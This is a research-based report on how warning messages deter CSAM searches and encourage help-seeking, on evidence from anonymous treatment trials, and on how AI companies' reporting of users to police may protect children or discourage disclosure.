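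The 2021 trial is the most direct test of how people behave when they think they are being watched. A warning that police can trace IP addresses stopped nearly a third of the men who would otherwise have tried to enter. A warning that the material might be illegal was about as effective, and warnings about harm to viewers or victims were less effective.

The therapeutic messages in the 2024 trial also cut attempts substantially, so a message can work without a threat. Any interruption may give a person time to reconsider, and an offer of therapy also implies that someone has noticed what he is doing.

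These men had clicked on an advertisement for lawful material and lost nothing by turning back. People who have used CSAM for years may be much harder to stop. For *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* (2022), Bailey, Allen and colleagues interviewed people arrested over such images. Most remembered no warnings, and those who did had clicked past them. One recalled a message about illegal images and added, "I carried on." But a study of arrested people will mostly miss anyone whom a warning stopped.

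A survey in Quinten, Lehmann and colleagues' *Preventing child sexual abuse material offending* (2025) suggests that some people underestimate how much the police monitor the internet, which warnings about detection could correct. The researchers asked 74 men convicted of CSAM offences and 2,764 members of the German public how far they saw the internet as a lawless space. The convicted men were much less likely than the public to think that the police leave most online activity unmonitored, probably because they had been caught.

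### Pornhub's scripted chatbot

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's deterrence chatbot, reThink, ran on Pornhub in the United Kingdom from March 2022. When a user entered a search term associated with CSAM, a warning page appeared with the chatbot on it. Users could press buttons to learn about the law and the Stop It Now helpline, or type a message. All the chatbot's replies were written in advance.

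Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that in 82% of the 2,178,513 browser sessions with a warning, the user triggered only one. One person could account for several sessions by using a second device or a private window. People sometimes describe the result as 82% of 2.8 million users, but 2.8 million is roughly the number of times the chatbot appeared.

Sessions with a single warning contained about 25 searches on average, so these users generally stayed on the site and searched for something else. Scanlan and colleagues classed only 5,637 sessions as persisting regardless of the warnings.

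It is harder to say how much of this the warning caused. The researchers had no data from before Pornhub introduced warnings, so they could not tell how many users would have made only one such search anyway. Some of the search terms could have referred to adults. Some users may also have decided that Pornhub did not have what they wanted and looked for it elsewhere.

In July 2023, Pornhub switched the chatbot off but left the warning page in place. That month, 0.088% of searches triggered a warning, compared with 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, and 0.101% in July 2021, before the chatbot was introduced. The chatbot may have deterred some searches that the warning page alone did not. The evidence is limited because the wording of the warning had also changed by July 2023 and searches for CSAM were falling over the whole period.

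Very few people went on to get help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times, received 1,656 requests for more information, and sent users to the Stop It Now website 490 times, or about once in every 5,700 appearances. Helpline staff identified 46 people who seemed to have come because of the chatbot or warning page, and who made at least 68 contacts in total. The count of 46 is uncertain because staff relied on what callers happened to mention, and some callers had seen warnings on other sites.

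One obstacle was the opening hours. People used the chatbot most at around 10 p.m., when the helpline was closed.

The callers had mixed motives. Several were panicking that they were on a watch list or would go to jail. Others wanted the helpline to remove the warning so they could carry on, and a few called to waste the staff's time. But some wanted to change and came back repeatedly. Fear of the police evidently brought some people to the helpline, as it had some of the ReDirection users in the Finnish survey.

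About one in five chatbot users typed messages instead of pressing buttons. Scanlan and colleagues read 132 conversations and judged that the bot had handled about half of the typed ones badly. Many were complaints, but one person asked why he liked young girls. That question is much closer to a disclosure than a search is, and a bot with a fixed set of replies was poorly equipped to answer it.

### Google's change from reporting to help

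Google has displayed a warning box above the results of searches for CSAM since 2013. In most countries, the box used to focus on where users could report abusive material. In February 2025, Google replaced it in 11 regions with a box that still mentioned illegality and consequences but focused on confidential, anonymous help. Where a suitable service existed, the new box included a button for it.

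Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, measured how often people made another CSAM-related search in the same session. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Google. They compared 696,653 sessions in nine countries that got the new box with 371,673 in five European countries where Google displayed no box at all. The calculation is known as difference-in-differences:

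> effect = (change where Google introduced the new box) − (change in the comparison countries)

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected both groups. The new box reduced repeat searches by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0), or about one session in 26. The reduction was 5.6 points in European countries alone.

This is the improvement over the old box, so the total effect of having a warning may be larger. The study measured only a short-term effect because it followed people only to the end of a session. Someone who gave up also looks the same in Google's records as someone who closed the page and opened a dark-web browser.

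The comparison between countries has weaknesses too. The researchers had less than four weeks of data from before the change, a short period for checking that the two groups followed similar trends. About five weeks after the launch, the arrest of a former politician in Denmark led many people there to search for news about CSAM. Such searches can trigger the same classifier, so they temporarily distorted the comparison group's figures.

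The old box encouraged users to report images to a hotline and did not threaten to report the users themselves, so the study does not test whether people fear being reported. Because Google changed the wording, layout and buttons together, the study also does not establish which of them made the difference.

Across the nine countries, users clicked a help button in 0.73% of sessions, or about 5,000 sessions in the sample. The United Kingdom was not among the nine because its old box already linked to Stop It Now. There, the share of sessions with a click rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. Since the old box linked to the same service, the increase must have come mainly from the new design and wording.

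The services' own records also show an increase. Umbach and colleagues estimate that the launch brought Kein Täter werden in Germany about 58 more website visitors a day and Stop It Now in the United Kingdom 33. Talking for Change in Canada and Stop It Now in Australia each gained about six a day, and Stop It Now in Ireland gained one. The German estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 7 to 108, partly because the service was also advertising on social media. The British, Irish and Australian figures are more reliable because they count only visitors who came through Google's box.

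### Which messages people clicked on Ahmia

The largest experiment on the wording of warnings was run on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web. Ahmia blocks searches that contain any of 1,281 banned terms and shows a warning page instead of results. The page links to ReDirection, the anonymous self-help programme. Ahmia does not track IP addresses or use persistent cookies, so the researchers could count searches and clicks but not people.

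*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 days of searches on Ahmia in 2025. Of 19.6 million searches, 3.1 million triggered a warning. Ahmia kept its old warning page for the first 70 days, then used a redesigned page with nine alternative messages for the next 70. On most days in the second period, every warning carried the same message, but on every tenth day Ahmia chose a message at random for each warning. Those seven random days, with 162,873 warnings, provide the strongest evidence because the messages were shown under the same conditions.

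Eight of the nine messages covered four themes, each in a negative and a positive version. The ninth was neutral and only described the programme.

| Theme | Main point | Mentions arrest | Mentions anonymity | Clicks on the random days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Viewing the images adds to the harm to children, or getting help can stop it | No | No | Most |
| Legality | Viewing puts you at risk of arrest, or help may reduce that risk | Yes | No | Middle |
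| Control | Getting help takes a single click | No | Yes | Middle |
| Distress | Searching causes shame and anxiety, or help can relieve them | No | No | Fewest of the four themes |
| Neutral | ReDirection aims to help you stop | No | No | Fewest overall (12.17%) |

The results imply that people clicked on about 20% of the strongest warnings, which used the negative version of the harm message, and about 13% of the weakest, excluding the neutral message. The differences between positive and negative versions were small.

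The overall click-through rate rose from 8.73% before the redesign to 15.67% after it. The wording of the eight persuasive messages accounts for only part of the increase. The neutral message reached 12.17%, so about half of the increase probably came from the new layout, which replaced a stack of separate panels with one page centred on ReDirection.

The experiment cannot show whether mentioning anonymity helped or mentioning arrest hurt. Only the control messages promised anonymous help, but they also stressed how easy it was to get. Both legality messages mentioned arrest, so there was no otherwise identical version without it. The harm messages, which mentioned neither, did best. To measure the effect of anonymity, Ahmia would have to show two messages that differed only in whether they promised it.

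The legality messages drew more clicks than the neutral message, so a reminder about arrest did not, on balance, drive people away from help. But the danger they described came from viewing CSAM, and the positive version presented help as a way to reduce that danger. Nobody tested a message saying that the helper might report the user, which would be very different. Ahmia's users also have less reason to believe they can be traced, because the software they use to reach the dark web hides their IP addresses.

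The most-clicked messages differed from those people tend to recommend. In another study by Ó Ciardha's team, included in Quinten and colleagues' conference presentation, 1,556 people who had disclosed borderline or illegal sexual behaviour online, or an interest in it, ranked messages by how likely they were to make someone seek help. They favoured messages about positive outcomes, such as less distress and more control, but on Ahmia the distress messages drew the fewest clicks of the four themes. The two studies involved different people, but the contrast is a reason for caution about surveys in which people say what would persuade them to get help.

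Neither the redesign nor the choice of message had a detectable effect on how often people searched for CSAM. Every blocked search in the study produced a warning of some kind, so these results don't show that warnings fail to deter searches on Ahmia. Searches for CSAM had already fallen by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, after the site introduced earlier measures, so the remaining searchers may be harder to deter.

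Ahmia's click-through rate was about 20 times as high as Google's, and anonymity is only one possible reason. People may well feel safer clicking on a link about sexual images of children if they know that the website cannot identify them. But Ahmia's warning replaces the search results, leaving little else to click on, while Google's appears above a page of other links. The Ahmia study also counts warnings, whereas the Google study counts whole sessions. And Google's classifier catches some people who are only looking for news.

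### From a click to treatment

Smith, Frost and Fisher (2026) report in *The power of warnings to prevent online child sexual abuse* that the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's partners displayed its warnings about 70 million times in 2024 and 2025, and that 682,730 users clicked through for help, or about one for every 100 warnings. A click only opens a web page, which the user may close a moment later. The partners include Google and TikTok, and Gaydio's *More than 70 million warnings sent* also lists ChatGPT among the services that use the warnings.

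The charity counts 81% of the resulting visits as "engaged", but a visit can qualify by lasting longer than ten seconds. This measure excludes most accidental clicks but can include visits too short for someone to learn how to manage a sexual interest in children.

Visitors to Stop It Now's *Worried about your online behaviour?* do not have to disclose anything. The page acknowledges that people may have arrived after an accidental search and tells them, "We don't track individual users." They can read about pornography use and the law, and call the helpline if they choose. ReDirection does not require visitors to disclose anything either. The number of clicks therefore measures interest in help, but not how candid people would be with a helper.

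In Canada, few visitors to Talking for Change seem to go on to ask for a referral. Six extra visitors a day would add up to more than 2,000 a year, while the programme received 73 referrals in the first nine months of 2024. Some of the visitors will have been relatives, students or journalists, and others may not have wanted therapy. But if even a tenth had asked for a referral, the number of clients coming forward would have roughly tripled.

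Clicks can also understate the effect of a warning. Smith and colleagues suggest that some people distrust the link and look up Stop It Now themselves later, which the charity cannot trace to the warning. Google's figures also exclude anyone who reads the phone number and dials it on another device. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 people searching for CSAM. Of those who had seen a warning, 17% said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said a warning had made them reflect on their behaviour or change it. However, people can easily claim in a survey to have reflected, and these respondents were still searching for CSAM.

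Warnings also seem to become less effective over time. The charity's busiest one runs on Mega, a cloud storage company that encrypts files so that it cannot see them. When the public reports a link to CSAM, Mega disables the account behind it and shows a warning to anyone who later tries to open the link. A company can therefore warn some users without reading their files. Between 1% and 2% of people who see the warning click through for help, but the rate has declined since the warning began in May 2024. New versions of the warnings on Google and Bing have reversed similar declines.

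Researchers need treatment trials that follow people for weeks or months to learn whether those who start a programme then stop viewing CSAM.

### Searching and disclosing

These studies show that a sign of being watched can stop people from acting, at least for the moment, but not that it makes them seek help. On Ahmia, people responded most to messages about harm to children, and on Google, clicks in Britain increased when help became more prominent. The 2024 decoy trial found that an offer of help can also stop people from acting, so companies can write warnings that both deter people searching for CSAM and encourage them to seek help.

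These results should not be applied to people who disclose an attraction. If a warning about tracing stops a man from searching for abuse images, he loses nothing he had a right to, and one fewer person may view a child's abuse. If it stops another man from telling a chatbot that he is attracted to children, it prevents no crime, and he may miss advice that would have helped him. If he lives with a child, the child may be less safe.

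Warnings seem able to reduce what people disclose. *The surprising power of a click requirement* (Epstein and Zankich, 2022) randomly assigned 1,500 people, nearly all from the United States and India, to see different warnings before a survey about inappropriate behaviour. People admitted to less after a strong warning than after a weak one, and less still if they had to click to acknowledge it. A commonly used terms-of-service warning made no difference.

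This suggests that a general statement in a chatbot's terms of service deters few disclosures, while a prominent warning about reporting could deter more. The effect of the warning would probably depend on whether it also made clear that attraction alone is not a reason for a report.

People considering whether to seek help seem to want to know where they stand legally. *Self-Help Seeking for People Concerned About Their Thoughts and Behaviors Regarding Children* (Seto, Roche and colleagues, 2025) lists the most viewed self-help pages on the American and British Stop It Now websites. The pages include "Can I get arrested for just having thoughts?" and "Is it illegal to be a paedophile?" Readers may be checking this before they tell anyone.

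A warning on Google has achieved little if it displaces someone to the dark web to find CSAM, but a chatbot notice that displaces someone to an anonymous helpline may get him better help than the chatbot would have given. The notice may instead lead him to tell nobody. None of these studies can show which outcome is more common, because they all began with people who were trying to reach sexual material.

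A search engine company can assume that nearly everyone who triggers a warning is looking for something, but a chatbot receives searches, requests and confessions in the same text box, sometimes from the same person. ChatGPT's warnings respond to attempts to find abusive material, so the evidence from Google and Pornhub is a fair guide to whether they will reduce such attempts. That evidence doesn't show whether a user who has just received a warning will still trust ChatGPT enough to ask it for help.

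## Whether help and reporting protect children

Warning a man and directing him to a treatment programme protects children only if he then changes his behaviour. A report protects a child only if someone acts on it in time. Researchers have tested treatment in several studies, but mainly for its effect on viewing CSAM and hardly at all for its effect on contact abuse. AI companies publish some counts of their reports but very little about the outcomes.

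### A trial of anonymous therapy

The strongest test of anonymous help is a randomised trial of Prevent It, the eight-week online course for people who view CSAM. Lätth, Landgren and colleagues (2022), who describe the trial in *Effects of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy on use of child sexual abuse material*, recruited 160 adults, mostly through dark-web forums, who had viewed CSAM in the past week. They interviewed participants mainly by online chat and never learned their identities.

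Half of the participants took Prevent It, in which they analysed what led them to view CSAM, planned for risky situations and practised other ways of handling their impulses. The other half took a placebo course of the same length, with similar-sounding modules but no techniques for changing behaviour. In one exercise, they wrote a letter to a child they had seen in CSAM. The same therapists sent written feedback to both groups. When the researchers later asked participants which course they had taken, fewer than half of each group thought it was the real therapy. A wish to please the therapists should therefore have affected both groups' answers about equally.

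Participants reported their CSAM viewing time each week, and it fell by about 15 minutes more per week in the Prevent It group than in the placebo group. The effect was small (d = 0.18), meaning that a randomly chosen Prevent It participant would do better than a randomly chosen placebo participant about 55% of the time. Among those who still answered at the end, about half in each group said they had viewed no CSAM in the past week, so Prevent It may have reduced viewing without getting more people to stop. The groups did not clearly differ in the time they spent socialising with children or touching them for sexual arousal.

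Many participants dropped out. Only 37 of the 80 people in the Prevent It group answered the questions at the end of treatment, compared with 50 of the 80 in the placebo group. A month later, only 16 and 24 did. In the Prevent It group, 23 people did not finish a single module, compared with four in the placebo group. Lätth and colleagues suggest starting more gently, since Prevent It asked people to change their behaviour from the first weeks.

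The groups also started from different levels, with the Prevent It group averaging 6.7 hours of viewing a week and the placebo group 4.8. An extra fall of 15 minutes each week adds up to about two hours over eight weeks, roughly the size of the initial gap. A few very heavy viewers whose viewing would have dropped anyway could therefore account for part of the effect.

Larger effects come from an updated nine-week version of the course, described in McMahan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Anonymous treatment for the prevention of child sexual abuse*. One trial randomly assigned 203 English-speaking people worried about sexual urges towards children to start the course or wait for it. Those who took it reported much weaker urges (d = 1.01). They also spent 1.87 fewer hours a week (d = 0.52) observing children for sexual purposes, which includes viewing CSAM. A second trial, with 206 people in Germany,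 Sweden and Portugal, had similar results, though most participants were in the German group.

The course may have improved, but the comparison also changed. People on a waiting list know they are not getting treatment, and they miss the attention and encouragement that the first trial's placebo group received. The waiting-list trials therefore measure the whole effect of being in the programme, while the first trial measured only what its specific techniques added. The whole effect is arguably more useful to a policymaker deciding whether to fund such a service, but it is also more vulnerable to bias, because people who have just finished a course may want to report that it worked.

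McMahan's thesis also offers some evidence that candid answers are useful. In the first trial, a cutoff on participants' ratings of their motivation to view CSAM correctly flagged 83% of the cases in which the person viewed it the following week, but also wrongly flagged 47% of the cases in which they did not. A therapist can use such a rough signal to decide whom to contact first, but it would be a poor basis for a report to the police.

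### The Dunkelfeld evaluation and its reanalysis

Germany's Dunkelfeld project offers much longer treatment, in person and with strong legal confidentiality. Its first evaluation, *The German Dunkelfeld Project* (Beier, Grundmann and colleagues, 2015), compared 53 men who had completed about a year of weekly group therapy with 22 men who had waited about a year for it.

The researchers had planned to assign men to the two groups at random, but gave this up because demand was high, staff were few, and they had ethical concerns about making distressed and possibly dangerous men wait. Instead, they later formed the comparison group from men who had filled in the questionnaires twice before starting treatment. Some of these men had waited because they first had to move to the city where therapy took place. The treated group included only men who had finished the programme and left out another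 38 who had dropped out. The two groups could therefore have differed in motivation as well as treatment.

After therapy, the treated men reported less loneliness, fewer beliefs that excuse abuse, and more confidence that they could control their sexual urges. The men on the waiting list showed no significant change. But the treated men's self-esteem fell, and the study found no significant reduction in offending. Of the 25 treated men who had ever sexually abused a child, five reported doing so again during the study period. Their acts ranged from voyeurism and showing children pornography to one case of genital touching. Of the 32 who had used CSAM, 29 continued.

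Five of the 21 treated men with no history of using CSAM also reported using it for the first time. Beier and colleagues acknowledge that some may have learned how from other men in their therapy group. The researchers later revised the programme to separate clients by type of offence and to work directly on stopping CSAM use.

Even the improvements in attitudes are less certain than they appear, because the original analysis tested each group separately for change. As Stephens and colleagues explain, Mokros and Banse later reanalysed the data to test whether the treated men had changed more than the men on the waiting list. The average difference suggested a small benefit from treatment but was not statistically significant.

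The two analyses can disagree because the same change is easier to detect in a larger group. Suppose both groups improved by 0.35 standard deviations. A standard test would find the improvement significant among the 53 treated men (p = 0.01) but not among the 22 who only waited (p = 0.12). The treatment would seem to work even though both groups had improved equally. The reanalysis does not show that the therapy failed, since 75 men are too few to rule out a useful effect.

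### What happened years later

*Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (Beier, Nentzl and colleagues, 2024) reports follow-up interviews with 56 of 110 eligible men, held one to 11 years after therapy (about six years on average). The interviewers were not the men's former therapists.

| | Before therapy | After therapy | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who used CSAM | 46 of 56 | 35 of 56 | 42 of 56 |
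| Men whose worst material showed abuse by an adult, sadism or bestiality | 34 | 17 | 18 |

Of the 46 men who had used CSAM before therapy, 41 (89.1%) used it again during follow-up, though many viewed less severe material than before. This may somewhat reduce demand for images of the worst abuse, but the men were still viewing images of real children.

The figures for contact abuse look better. Of the 26 men who had sexually abused a child before therapy, two (7.7%) did so again during follow-up. None of the other 30 reported a first offence. With so few men, the true rate of repeat abuse could be from about 2% to 24%. The study had no untreated group, so it can't show how many would have abused a child without therapy. The 54 men who were not interviewed may have done worse than those who were.

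The two repeat cases show how treatment can fail. One man, who had abused his own daughter many times, later abused his girlfriend's eight-year-old son while taking medication to lower his testosterone. The other had joined an aftercare group without telling his therapists that he was on probation for child sexual abuse, even though German secrecy laws protected what he told them. Someone outside the project eventually reported him to the police.

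### Self-reports and criminal records

König (2025), in *The German 'Dunkelfeld' Approach*, argues that these results could even indicate harm. Research on convicted offenders suggests that intensive treatment can increase reoffending among those at low risk, and many Dunkelfeld clients are low-risk by standard measures. König also objects that the project's anonymity prevents researchers from checking clients' criminal records, which are preferred to self-reports under guidelines for evaluating such treatment. König doubts that anonymity is necessary, because every patient at a related clinic in Zurich voluntarily gave personal information.

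The evidence from Zurich is weak because it excludes anyone who stayed away for fear of giving a name. Criminal records would also have been nearly useless in the first German evaluation. The authorities knew of none of the offences that the treated men reported, so official records would have shown a perfect result for the programme even though 29 men were still using CSAM. *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse in the 'Dunkelfeld'*, a reply to König, similarly argues for relying on self-reports when most offences stay hidden.

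Self-reports have the opposite weakness because they depend on clients' honesty. If a reporting duty led clients to hide their offences, a programme could appear to be preventing abuse when it was not.

*Effectiveness of a web-based intervention for individuals who committed sexual offenses* (Fromberger, Schröder and colleagues, 2026) reports a German trial that randomly assigned 369 convicted offenders under court supervision to either an online therapy or a placebo course about healthy living. The therapy did not improve the main outcome, a questionnaire about risk factors for abuse. But the researchers had to warn participants beforehand that their supervision officers could see their answers. This gave people in both groups good reason to appear safe, which could have hidden a real difference between the groups. On a separate questionnaire, the therapy group did report reduced sexual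 interest in children. Data on officially recorded reoffences should follow after September 2030.

Secrecy could also remove a reason to change, as Beier and colleagues suggested in their 2015 evaluation. They noted that the men faced no prosecution for what they disclosed in the study and that most had never been caught. But secrecy also let therapists hear about continuing abuse and work on stopping it. A user at risk of abusing a child may need both a safe place to talk and a realistic fear of arrest if he offends.

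### What OpenAI's reports count

OpenAI sent 75,027 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. The increase could come from more users, more image uploads, better detection or a greater readiness to report, so it does not mean that abuse involving ChatGPT rose 79-fold.

The number of people reported is unknown. OpenAI says in its report for the period that it may send several reports about the same user or file. The total also includes supplementary reports on the worst cases, which are probably the most likely to protect a child quickly, but OpenAI does not count them separately.

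It also does not separate uploaded images from text. The 75,027 reports covered 74,559 pieces of content, which OpenAI describes as items "such as images or videos". If OpenAI counted both in the same way, at least 468 reports must have contained no files. Some of these may have been about text alone, and others may have been supplements to earlier reports. The number of reports without files could be much higher, because one report can contain many files.

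Reports about images and reports about confessions have different benefits and harms. An uploaded abuse image is evidence of a crime and may help the police identify the child. Reporting it is unlikely to deter someone who only wants to talk about an attraction, provided he understands the difference. Reporting a confession could also help the police find a child in danger, but it would do more to frighten other people who want help. Readers cannot tell from a combined total how often OpenAI reports people for what they disclose.

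The count of 75,027 reports that OpenAI sent to NCMEC also does not include how many the police investigated, how many people they arrested or how many children they found. Some reports may have led to a child's rescue, while others may have concerned an old image that the police already knew about. Without those outcomes, the count is a poor measure of how much OpenAI's reporting protects children.

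### More than 200 referrals to the police

OpenAI counts its referrals over possible violence separately. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so readers cannot tell whether referrals rose after the company loosened its criteria.

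Even with these gaps, OpenAI sends far more child-safety reports than violence referrals. In 2025, it sent about 37,500 such reports a quarter, nearly 190 times the number of violence referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Software can recognise known abuse images, which OpenAI must then report, but a person usually has to judge how serious a threat is.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country or their outcomes. For at-risk users, the most useful figures to add would be the number of referrals about sexual danger to a child and how many of those began with someone asking for help.

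### Cases in which a company did or did not report

The Tumbler Ridge attack is the clearest example of what can go wrong when a company bans a user without telling the police. According to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the 18-year-old user killed eight people and injured about 25 roughly eight months after the ban.

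The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. O'Leary writes that OpenAI found a second account after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to police. A referral in June 2025 would have given police a chance to intervene, though nobody can know whether they would have had the grounds or the means to prevent the attack.

A report by OpenAI led to an arrest in Florida. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), relaying a story from USA Today, describes a 25-year-old man who began telling ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026. He later threatened to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office.

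When the police checked on the woman, she told them he had been harassing her by phone, text and social media. She had saved screenshots of many of the messages. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, under a deal that gave him eight years of probation and no prison sentence. This is a fairly strong example of a report that protected someone, because the police had the woman's evidence as well as the chat.

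The later Florida case, in which Anthropic reported a threat to shoot at a sheriff's office, is less clear. Constantin reports that the woman wrote the threat on 26 September 2026 and said the next day that she had a new gun. After her arrest, she said she used AI like a "diary". Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism, so writing the message may be a crime even if she never meant to act on it.

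A case from Brazil is closer to child protection, though it also concerns violence. Rijo describes the arrest of a farmer whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

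The officer who read the Florida man's chats likewise saw only his side. When someone is seeking help with an attraction to children, the chatbot's messages could matter a great deal. If a chatbot asks a man what he imagines when he is alone with a child, his answer may be part of an attempt to stay safe. Police who haven't seen the question might read the answer as a fantasy he volunteered, or even as a plan.

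These cases all concern threats of violence, and none began with someone disclosing a sexual attraction to children. A man who says he is afraid he will abuse a child has not made a threat. The cases show that a company can spot a serious threat in a private conversation and that the police can act on it. But they are a poor guide to how often reports are right, because a report that leads to an arrest is much more likely to make the news than one that sends officers to a harmless person's home.

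### How many lost help-seekers would offset one abuser caught

A reporting rule could protect children by catching an abuser and endanger others by driving away people whom help would have kept from offending. A simple calculation can show how many people the rule would have to drive away to cancel out one abuser caught:

> *N* = *B* ÷ (*p* × *r*)

- *N* is the number of lost help-seekers that would offset one abuser caught.
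- *B* is the number of children whom catching the abuser protects.
- *p* is the number of children whom the average help-seeker would go on to abuse without help.
- *r* is the share of that abuse that help would prevent.

Assume, for illustration, that catching one abuser protects one child (*B* = 1), and that 100 help-seekers would together abuse ten children without help (*p* = 0.1). Both numbers are invented. The result then depends on how well help works:

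| Share of abuse that help prevents (*r*) | Lost help-seekers that offset one abuser caught (*N*) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 33 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0% | No number would be enough |

The first row is about as optimistic as the research allows. Fromberger and colleagues cite an analysis that combined 21 meta-analyses of treatment for people who had already committed sexual offences. On average, treatment reduced the odds of reoffending by a third, which would mean about seven repeat offenders instead of ten. But the effect was smaller in better studies, and people who have never offended may respond differently.

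If catching an abuser protects three children instead of one, every number in the table triples. If the lost help-seekers have already abused a child, *p* may be much higher. With *p* at 0.5 and *r* at 30%, losing only about seven of them would offset catching one abuser. About that many abusers referred themselves to the Maryland clinic each year before the law changed.

The answer still depends above all on the effect of help. The other two numbers change the size of the trade-off, but there is no trade-off if help prevents no abuse. If König is right that treatment may increase offending in some low-risk people, *r* could be negative for them, in which case driving them away from treatment would protect children. The existing studies cannot rule this out for contact abuse. They do give some reason to think that help reduces CSAM use, which the calculation leaves out. Including it would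 require a judgment, which no formula can supply, about how many hours of viewing are as harmful as the abuse of one child.

The table also assumes that a person driven away loses effective treatment. Someone who decides not to confide in a chatbot usually loses only a conversation, which probably helps much less than nine weeks with a therapist. Some may call an anonymous helpline instead and be better off. The loss is greatest if the chatbot would have persuaded a person to start treatment he would otherwise never have considered.

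The calculation starts from an abuser being caught rather than from a report, and some reporting rules will catch abusers at much higher rates than others. Reporting everyone who uploads CSAM should catch many offenders while deterring relatively few people who want to talk. Requiring reports on everyone who discloses an attraction would mostly produce reports on people who had not abused a child, and would give all of them a reason to stay silent.

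Researchers could measure *r*, but only with a very large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 7% in the share of people who abuse a child, they would need about 2,700 participants, even if nobody dropped out. That is more than seven times as many as in the largest trial described here. Prevent It took 29 months to recruit its first 160 participants, and at that rate recruitment alone would take about 40 years.
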